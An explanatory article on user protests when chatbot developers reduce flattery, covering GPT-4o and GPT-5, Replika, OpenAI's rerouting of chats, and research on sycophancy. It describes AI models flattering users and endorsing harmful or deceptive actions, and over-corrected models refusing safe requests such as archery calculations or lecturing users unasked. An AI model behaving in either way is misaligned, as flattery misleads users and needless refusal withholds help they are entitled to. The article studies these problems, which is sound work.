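# When users protest a less flattering AI model: telling real harm from lost flattery

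## Personality changes, flattery and the question a protest raises

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, systems that have learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers retrain or replace these models several times a year. A new version may be better at a task such as arithmetic, but it may also have a different personality, meaning its tone, agreeableness or boundaries have changed. Sometimes the developer makes the model flatter its users less, and some of them protest that the chatbot has got worse. They may have noticed a real loss, or they may miss the praise. The developer has to work out which, often from complaints that would read much the same in either case.

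Most of the evidence concerns two OpenAI models. GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model so flattering. GPT-5 followed in August 2025; OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a single system that answers some questions quickly and thinks longer about others. In a launch post quoted by Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI called it "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus (*Egy korszak véget ér*). Users protested when GPT-5 displaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. It retired both models from ChatGPT in February 2026.

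### Where a chatbot's personality comes from

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up many habits of speech that nobody chose. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) explains that the guide covers personality and style as well as honesty. The developer decides how much each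 signal counts. One signal may come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

The last lever is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it in an evening without retraining the model, but the changes can have unexpected effects. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the April 2025 update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. Users can also add their own instructions, or pick a preset personality if the developer offers one.

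Two studies from the autumn of 2026 make it hard to defend the simple form of the usual view that most of a model's flattery comes from users' own approval. On that view, people reward agreement, so a model that learns from their rewards learns to agree. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause.

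*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose makers publish a copy after each training stage. After the example-answer stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced deference to a claim in the user's question back to pre-training. It found that dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every model after later training. The two studies do not fully agree, since Yang and colleagues saw plenty of caving in models that had only been pre-trained. However, their simulated users escalated to arguments and citations,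 while those in Yao and colleagues' study only objected.

Neither study tested a product with live feedback from hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that such feedback can make an already agreeable model more sycophantic. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. So flattery probably starts early, with the developer's choice of training text and examples, and feedback can amplify it. Users who loved the old model did not necessarily ask for its flattery, and a developer will not make a model frank just by discarding their ratings.

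### Flattery, warmth and over-correction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Courtesy and agreeing with someone who is right do not count.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that selling forty cups a day will cover the pitch fee, beans and milk for her coffee cart, so she is handing in her notice on Friday and can't wait. Her arithmetic is fine, but she has left out any pay for herself.

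A flattering reply praises her careful planning, tells her that few people have her courage, and offers to draft the resignation letter. A warm but frank reply shares her excitement, then points out that at forty cups she would be working for nothing, and suggests she work out how many cups would also cover her rent before she resigns. A cold reply reads: "Your calculation omits wages. At forty cups your income is zero." The warm and cold replies both give her the same warning, which the flattering reply leaves out.

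*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that separates these cases. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference or a view of herself), the reply moves towards that cue, and the movement makes the reply less accurate, less critical of a doubtful premise or less complete. The coffee-cart message contains such a cue. The flattering reply moves towards it and builds on the faulty sums, so it meets all three conditions. If she had included a wage, "yes, your figures work" would have been plain agreement. Somebody still has to judge whether the third condition is met, and the test has so far been tried only in a 48-item pilot.

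Specialists disagree about borderline cases of sycophancy. On a scale from −3 to +3, the researchers surveyed by Ye and colleagues gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74, which is clearly sycophantic, but rated deference that shows only in tone or in avoiding criticism at 0.21, close to neutral. Benchmarks also disagree about which models are most sycophantic. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures caving to factual objections, but the least on one that measures validation in personal advice. GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on that second benchmark, whatever OpenAI's own tests showed. People who protested against GPT-5 were therefore objecting to a model that still flattered users, but less and in fewer ways.

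Flattery also varies by topic. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, checks whether the model pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If other chatbots are similar, the people who confide in them will notice a cut in flattery most.

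Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Warmth can exist without sycophancy, as the coffee-cart example shows, but training tends to produce the two together. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Retraining three of the models on cold rewrites caused no comparable increase in errors.

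By contrast, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after users complained that it was cold, and its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Both results can be true, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, while a developer can also watch for sycophancy. Still, the friendlier GPT-5 was meant to use phrases such as "good question" more often, which could be warmth or unearned praise, depending on the question.

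Over-correction means reducing sycophancy so far that the model becomes cold, preachy or needlessly contrary. An over-corrected reply to the coffee-cart message might tell her to take a breath, recite the failure rate of small businesses and never mention the missing wage. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges faults of this kind in the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant. When a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, that version began with a long preamble about what it could not do. When another user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring them that they were not broken. OpenAI did not attribute these faults to its work against sycophancy, and the archery reply looks more like misplaced safety caution, but a user cannot tell which of the two caused a reply.

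Over-correcting for flattery can also affect the substance of a model's answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushes back without evidence. After training, one of them, a Llama model from Meta, gave way about 33 points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Three of the four models showed such a trade-off on three of four question sets, and the training did not make the fourth model give way less often. A user who complains that the new version won't listen may therefore be describing a measurable defect.

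### Five explanations for a protest

The new model may do some tasks worse. OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as creative ideation, to GPT-5. That does not prove GPT-5 was worse at ideation, but it concerns task performance, which a developer can check by giving both models the same task. The archery refusal is also a question of task performance, regardless of its tone.

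Alternatively, the model's work may be as good as before, but its manner may be colder or preachier than frankness requires. The developer can address this complaint by changing the tone and keeping every correction, as in the warm but frank reply about the coffee cart.

Switching models can also hurt users regardless of which model is better. Disruption harm is the distress or lost work that the switch itself causes. For example, a novelist who has spent a year learning which instructions produce usable dialogue has to start again. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or romance, grieved when their companion's personality changed. Their grief is evidence of harm, but it is poor evidence about which model is better, because a switch from a frank companion to a flattering one could also cause it.

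Some users mainly resent losing the choice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit everyone, and the company promised users more control. Legacy access, which lets people keep choosing the older model, addresses this complaint but also brings back whatever was wrong with that model.

Some users also miss agreement they had not earned. A few say so cheerfully, as in the line that heads Caddy (2026), *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*: "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits." Many others would sincerely deny it, because someone who mistook the old model's praise for sound judgement will experience its loss as a drop in quality and report it as one. Three-quarters of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed believe users prefer sycophantic replies.

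More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Fortune (2026) quoted a user mourning GPT-4o, who wrote that other models can say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". That might describe a warmth the newer models lack, a bond that the retirement was about to break, or the pleasure of constant validation. Quite possibly it describes all three, in proportions the user could not have stated. The woman with the coffee cart, a year on, is a similar case. The new model writes clumsier emails to her suppliers, lectures her about risk, has upset her routine and no longer calls her brilliant, and she can't switch back. All five explanations apply to her, so proof that she misses the praise would not show that the new emails are good.

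### What a wrong reading costs

A developer who mistakes lost flattery for real harm may restore a model that does damage. OpenAI itself said that its April 2025 update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even where the actions involved deception or illegality. In their experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The Decoder reported that users still consistently preferred the sycophantic models. Some of the harm therefore falls on people who don't use the model, such as a friend who does not get an apology, while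 its users have little reason to complain.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss users who are right. If OpenAI had assumed that users who complained about GPT-5.2 Instant only missed being flattered, the model would have kept refusing safe questions and consoling people who had not asked for comfort. This mistake is also hard for a developer to notice. If it treats displeasure as a sign that the model has become more honest, it will take even complaints about an over-corrected chatbot as evidence of success.

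## What developers did when users protested

Developers have had to respond to such protests several times since 2023, usually within days or weeks and with little evidence beyond the complaints. In one early case, which concerned sex rather than flattery, the developer let existing customers go back to the old version, a remedy OpenAI later used too.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Replika is a companion app from the American company Luka that lets users design and chat with a virtual friend, partner or mentor. The company said it had 2 million users in March 2023, 250,000 of them paying (Tong, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023). A $69.99 annual subscription let users make the chatbot a romantic partner. In early February 2023, the chatbots began refusing erotic roleplay. People who had exchanged explicit messages with them for years got the reply "Let's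 do something we're both comfortable with."

On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. In Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the authority objected that the app had no age check, gave children wholly unsuitable replies and put emotionally vulnerable people at risk. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay for adults. The timing suggests a connection, but Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that neither the ban nor investors had prompted the change and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. According to Motherboard, some users had complained in 2021 that their chatbots made uninvited sexual advances, in some cases after the users had told the app they were underage.

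Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who regarded his chatbot Lily Rose as his wife, told Tong she had become "a shell of her former self". Another user said the company had "basically lobotomized" his Replika. The Decoder quoted people who said the change had damaged their mental health, and reported that for some users the filter also blocked non-erotic relationship talk. Luka could have checked that last complaint in an afternoon by sending the filter harmless messages, but no test of the chatbot could confirm or refute the others, which were reports of grief.

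Luka restored the old version on 24 March, about seven weeks after removing it. Only users who had joined before 1 February 2023 could switch to it. Luka also planned a separate app for romance, with advice from relationship experts and psychologists. To explain the reversal, Kuyda cited users' stories of how their chatbots' personalities had vanished, but no data. She wrote that the only remedy was to return their partners "exactly the way they were".

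A day later she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. This figure doesn't show how many users the change had hurt, because it covers a single night and the eligible users may have included many who had long since stopped opening the app. Butterworth happened to see the news on Reddit that night and restored Lily Rose at three in the morning.

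Luka had removed intimacy, but a Replika that declined sex could still flatter its user. The episode is therefore good evidence that a sudden change can distress people, but almost no evidence about how they react when a chatbot stops praising them. Luka was also not a neutral judge of what its users needed. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that the company had promoted sexual content more heavily once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. The Garante later fined Luka €5 million.

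### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison noted at the time that ordinary ChatGPT accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said the company had wanted to simplify the choice of models for 700 million weekly users (TechBriefly, 2025).

Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of users. Some had lost a working routine, or suspected that the new system was quietly sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt a personal loss. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression.

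The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. He also published a list of fixes, which Willison reproduced. Plus subscribers would get twice as many GPT-5 messages, and ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering. In the same list, Altman admitted that the switcher that chooses between quick and slower answers had been broken for much of launch day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

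So some of the users who called the new model stupid on 7 August were right, though the cause had nothing to do with its personality. A developer who attributed all the first-day anger to lost flattery would have missed an outage. Researchers who use posts from that day to show that GPT-5 was a worse model are also partly measuring the effects of a broken switch.

VentureBeat reported that by 12 August GPT-4o was back in the model menu by default for all paying users, who no longer had to turn on a setting to find it. Free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

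OpenAI cited feedback as its evidence. Turley called the failure to keep GPT-4o available in the interim "a miss" and said the level of attachment had surprised him. Altman wrote in a long post on 10 August that the company had been tracking such attachment for about a year, as Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) shows. Both may be true, since OpenAI could have tracked the attachment and still misjudged its strength. Altman also treated two of the explanations for a protest differently. He called the sudden removal a mistake because people depended on the old models in their work. He was much warier about emotional dependence, and wrote that if a user is fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that".

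Restoring access to the older model was quick and cheap, but it did not show whether GPT-5 was worse. It brought back working routines, companions and flattery together, so in practice it could not separate real harm from lost flattery.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself friendlier in mid-August. The announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, gave no figures for the internal sycophancy tests and compared the new version with the earlier GPT-5, not with GPT-4o. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising what a user types differs from sycophancy. The objection is fair, but OpenAI could answer it by giving the model poor questions and counting how often it still calls them good.

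OpenAI restored the old model, raised message limits, repaired the switcher and softened the tone within about a week, so nobody can say which change calmed its subscribers.

### Rerouting emotional conversations

Subscribers who had won back GPT-4o soon found that another model sometimes answered even when they had selected it. OpenAI had announced this plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). If its system detected signs of acute distress, for example, ChatGPT would pass the conversation to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before replying), whichever model the user had picked. The company cited its own tests, in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

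By late September, users were complaining. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reported answers labelled "GPT‑5 used" in conversations set to GPT-4o, and said the switch altered the depth and intensity of symbolic writing and artistic dialogue. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater".

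Turley replied within days, in a statement that Willison posted on 28 September. He wrote that OpenAI was testing a safety router that switched models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He said the router applied to "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was much broader than the original plan, which was for acute distress.

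Two of the claims in these complaints could be checked without any psychology. Users said that OpenAI was replacing the model they had chosen, and OpenAI confirmed it. They also said that OpenAI wasn't telling them properly, and the fact that users must ask to be told about the switch supports this. It is harder to say whether the substitute replies were worse, and the answer probably depends on who was writing. Someone in danger may well have been better off with the stricter model, but a poet working on an elegy, which is also an emotional topic, may not have been.

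OpenAI kept the router but changed which model received sensitive messages. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick default model, with guidance from mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this version handled signs of distress as well as the slower reasoning model did, so sensitive messages sent to GPT-4o and other quick models would now go to GPT-5 Instant. Later that month OpenAI listed the rerouting among its safety improvements. It also added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

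OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August with that of 3 October, using new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance. Other language models grade the replies, mainly on whether they avoid content that OpenAI's policies forbid. This is a sensible way to test whether the new default was safer by the company's own rules, but it does not measure how often the router interrupted users who were not in distress, which most angered the people writing fiction.

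### A personality menu

In October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 followed, and OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped both. Users could pick a base style, such as Friendly, and turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use up or down.

Tone settings address some complaints better than legacy access does. A person who found GPT-5 cold can choose a kinder tone without returning to an older model and its faults, and the default stays the same for everyone else. The settings help less when a user's instructions worked only on GPT-4o, because a friendlier GPT-5.2 is still a different model.

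Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a warmth control may also bring back some flattery, so a developer who offers one has to test for sycophancy at every setting, including the warmest. If people who miss the old model choose the warm setting and are content with it even though it corrects them just as often, the developer also learns that they missed the old model's warmth.

### GPT-4o's retirement

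On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the newer models now had the personality improvements and settings GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. GPT-5, the model that had set off the protest, would be retired on the same date.

Users petitioned against the decision to retire GPT-4o and, Fortune reported, begged Altman to keep it available. When Fortune asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the published notice, where the company had written that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users" and that it had not made the decision lightly. OpenAI retired the model on the scheduled date.

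Fifteen days is a short time to call "plenty of notice". Platformer's column on the August protest had argued that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's defence, subscribers had already had six months since GPT-4o's return to switch, but many had no reason to start until they knew the date.

OpenAI gave the most time to organisations and developers, whose losses were easiest to describe as lost work. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT they tailor to particular jobs. Developers who use GPT-4o in their own software through OpenAI's API saw no change when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. For later changes, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes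 a similar arrangement that lets workspaces turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. For individuals, OpenAI offers a help page, *What to expect when models change*, which acknowledges that losing a familiar model can upset people who relied on it in stressful moments and directs them to crisis support if they need it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that advance notice doesn't stop users from grieving a model. The company announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing three Claude 3 models and shut off access two months later. Platformer reports that around 200 people then held a funeral, with eulogies, in a San Francisco warehouse. The notice had given them time to prepare, though, and none of them had lost a day's work to a sudden shutdown.

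The replacement that OpenAI offered in January was also temporarily weakened. Around 10 January, the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower version, spends on a problem. It accidentally reduced the time for the Extended setting too, which users choose when they want the most thorough answer, and restored it on 4 February. A subscriber who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 Thinking on that setting in the week of the announcement was unknowingly testing a weakened model. The successors did not last long either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, and scheduled the withdrawal of GPT-5.2 Instant for 3 June. Users who had adjusted one of these models to resemble GPT-4o could not be sure that the same settings would produce the same manner in the next one.

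### Complaints that developers accepted as over-correction

In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI told its most attached users that the new models were ready. It also acknowledged a common complaint about the new models, saying it was still working on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

OpenAI adjusted the tone of its default model four times in under eight weeks, which suggests that it was working by trial and error, guided by users' reactions. On 22 January it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. On 10 February it made the replies "more measured and grounded". GPT-5.3 Instant replaced the model on 3 March, and on 16 March an update to that version cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

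When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant in March, it admitted that the model's tone could feel "cringe" because the model was overbearing and made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The company said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Data Phoenix wrote that the tone had reportedly driven some subscribers to cancel.

OpenAI offered user feedback and pairs of replies from the two models as evidence. It reported that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less in fields such as medicine, law and finance when it could search the web, and 19.7% less when it could not. It published no figures for tone, and said that problems with tone do not always show up in benchmarks. That is true of many existing benchmarks, but a developer could count unrequested reassurance, or refusals of safe requests, as easily as it counts errors.

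One of OpenAI's own examples shows why the count would be useful. The company presented GPT-5.3 Instant's answer to the question about finding love in San Francisco as an improvement because it dropped the opening reassurance. The new answer does start less presumptuously, but it later suggests that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", a group it describes as thoughtful and emotionally deep, and tells the user "You might not be the problem". The model also mentions the user's coming move to New York, so it may have been drawing on earlier conversations. Even so, it looks like the new answer replaced the lecture with flattery. A user who disliked being consoled might well prefer the new reply, though it might be no more honest.

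OpenAI left GPT-5.2 Instant available to paying users for three months. It has since given 30 days' notice of retirement for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, an older reasoning model. Some people relied on even a version that OpenAI found embarrassing to do their work.

Anthropic made a comparable correction before any public protest. It had trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, to push back against users, but its testers found that the pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced it in the next model, Opus 4.5, and then published two tests that gave very different results on the downsides of this change.

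In one test, a Claude model plays a user in a troubling scenario over dozens of exchanges, and another model grades the replies. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. These results suggest that Anthropic made Opus 4.5 more pleasant with little or no added sycophancy or encouragement of delusions.

In the other test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared with it, in which an older Claude model might already have been flattering them, and had each new model write the next reply as if it had written the earlier ones. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic thinks the reduced pushback is the likely reason for Opus 4.5's low score and describes a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The models differ in other ways, so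 the comparison cannot prove this. But a chatbot's willingness to disagree matters most for users in the situation this test imitates, deep in a conversation that has already gone wrong.

The trade-off need not be permanent. Anthropic later added training data on relationship guidance, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in those conversations. It also improved in other areas. This approach targets the topics where flattery is common instead of making the model more argumentative about everything.

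### Changes kept, and the newest models

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, made a blunter change in late 2025 when it barred people under 18 from open-ended chat. It kept the ban despite complaints from teenagers who missed the chatbots. Those complaints did not bear on the company's reason for the ban, because it was not claiming that the chatbots had become better company. Like Replika's filter, the ban removed a relationship rather than a habit of flattery, and it provides little evidence about how adults respond to a franker model.

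GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no rollback of the model and no correction of its tone through 30 October. Users may still have objected, since release notes record only what the company changed.

| Change | Main complaint | Evidence the developer cited | Decision and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika drops erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Loss of a partner | Users' stories | Restored for earlier users after about seven weeks |
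| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | Broken routines, lost companion, no choice | Feedback | Return promised in one day; default for all paying users in five |
| GPT-5's tone, August 2025 | Too formal | Feedback; internal sycophancy tests without figures | Made warmer in about a week |
| Sensitive chats rerouted, September 2025 | Chosen model overridden, poor disclosure | Internal safety tests | Kept; new destination model on 3 October |
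| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Loss of the model | Low use; new personality settings | Carried out 15 days after the announcement |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's tone, early 2026 | Preachy, presumptuous | Feedback; paired replies | Adjusted twice, then replaced on 3 March |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's pushback, 2025 | Excessive, according to testers | Internal testing | Reduced in Opus 4.5 |
| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, late 2025 | Loss of the chats | Safety of minors | Kept |

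## Why approval and benefit can diverge, and how a test could tell

Luka restored the old Replika because of users' stories, and OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by citing how few people still chose it. Such stories and choices are evidence of what users like. Treating them as evidence of what is good for users requires assuming that what people prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) spells out. That assumption does little harm for many products, but flattery pleases people whether or not it helps them.

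### Impulsive and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how the assumption can fail even when a company wants only to make its users happy. They imagine a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been kind.

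Their model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it. The considered self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive self will behave once inside. The user then works through a stream of items such as posts or videos, and four quantities settle how the visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
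- *W* is what she could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self into taking the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and cost her W apiece. So, for a user who visits at all:

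average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The company can observe how long a session lasts but not how much the user benefits. In an invented example, v is 3, W is 1, q is ½ and p is zero, so the user reads two items and gains 4. The company then changes something, and her sessions grow to three items. If the change held her real interest for longer (q rises to ⅔), she now gains 6. If it made the content harder to stop reading (p rises to ½), she gains only 3. An A/B test of session length would show the same increase in both cases.

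If the company keeps raising the moreishness, her sessions will grow to six items, at which point p is 0.8 and her benefit is zero. If it raises the moreishness any further, she stops visiting, which looks to the company like a keen customer suddenly quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

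Reducing flattery reverses this process. If praise helps keep people chatting, removing it shortens their sessions and leaves them better off. But sessions also shorten when the answers get less useful, so a fall in use is ambiguous too.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company check whether longer sessions go with higher satisfaction in surveys, or ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they actually spend. It can also measure both how many people visit and how long they stay, because the considered self decides whether to visit. Fewer visitors with longer sessions would suggest moreish content.

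These remedies suit crisps better than flattery, because the guest knows that she has eaten too many. Someone whom a chatbot has wrongly convinced that her business plan is sound doesn't know that anything is wrong, even on reflection. She would say in a survey that the conversation was time well spent, and she would come back the next day. To detect the harm, a developer needs evidence other than her opinion, or her opinion after she has seen how the plan turned out.

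### A worked example

Again the numbers are invented. Suppose that users' ratings reward flattery at half the rate they reward quality, while flattery slightly reduces the real benefit because it hides mistakes:

rating = quality + 0.5 × flattery

benefit = quality − 0.3 × flattery

| Model | Quality | Flattery | Rating | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Better new model | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.75 | 6.35 |
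| Worse new model | 5 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 4.85 |

Ratings fall whichever new model the developer releases, and only the last column distinguishes the models. The worse model's rating does fall further, but the developer could use that difference only if it knew how much of a rating comes from flattery. That proportion probably differs between users and topics.

Both new models have 2.5 points less flattery than the old one, which lowers their ratings by 1.25 points. Quality would have to rise by 1.25 points to keep ratings level, but users are better off as long as quality falls by less than 0.75. If the change in quality is between those limits, users benefit from the new model but rate it lower than the old one.

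Some models in that range do give weaker help. A new model with a quality of 5.5 would get a rating of 5.75 and a benefit of 5.35, which is still above the old model's benefit of 5.1. Users who complained of weaker answers would be right, and the developer should improve the answers, but restoring the old model would leave users worse off.

### The Facebook experiment

Unlike in the example, nobody can measure benefit directly. Economists have faced the same problem in studying Facebook, which people choose to use and say they value. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared users randomly assigned to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections with users who kept theirs active. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. Their subjective wellbeing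 rose and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

After four weeks without Facebook, users used it much less than the comparison group and valued it less than they otherwise would have. The lower valuation matters most for a chatbot developer, because it means that users' earlier estimates of what Facebook was worth to them were probably too high.

A successor study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election, about twenty times as many people as in any earlier experiment of this kind. It offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Because everyone gave up the platform at first, both groups knew the study was about quitting,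 which made them less likely to drop out at different rates or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the control group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041 more, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. The average psychological intervention in a review the researchers cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

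The 2025 experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave Facebook, the people most like the users who protest when a chatbot changes. Participants also left one by one while their friends stayed, whereas a developer usually retires a model for everyone. They spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, so the experiment compared Facebook with the next-best app more than with life offline. A developer's experiment would likewise compare GPT-4o with whatever its users open instead.

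Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, have since used the design on 625 ChatGPT users, who gave up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break made people slightly less lonely but had no significant effect on their emotional state. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected cheating, and 81% of the fourteen-day participants who finished the study complied fully. However, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because they stood to earn $80 and the others less than $6. This difference can distort the results if the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed. The experiment also took away every assistant. To learn about flattery, a developer would have to let people keep their chatbot and vary its personality.

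### What each explanation predicts

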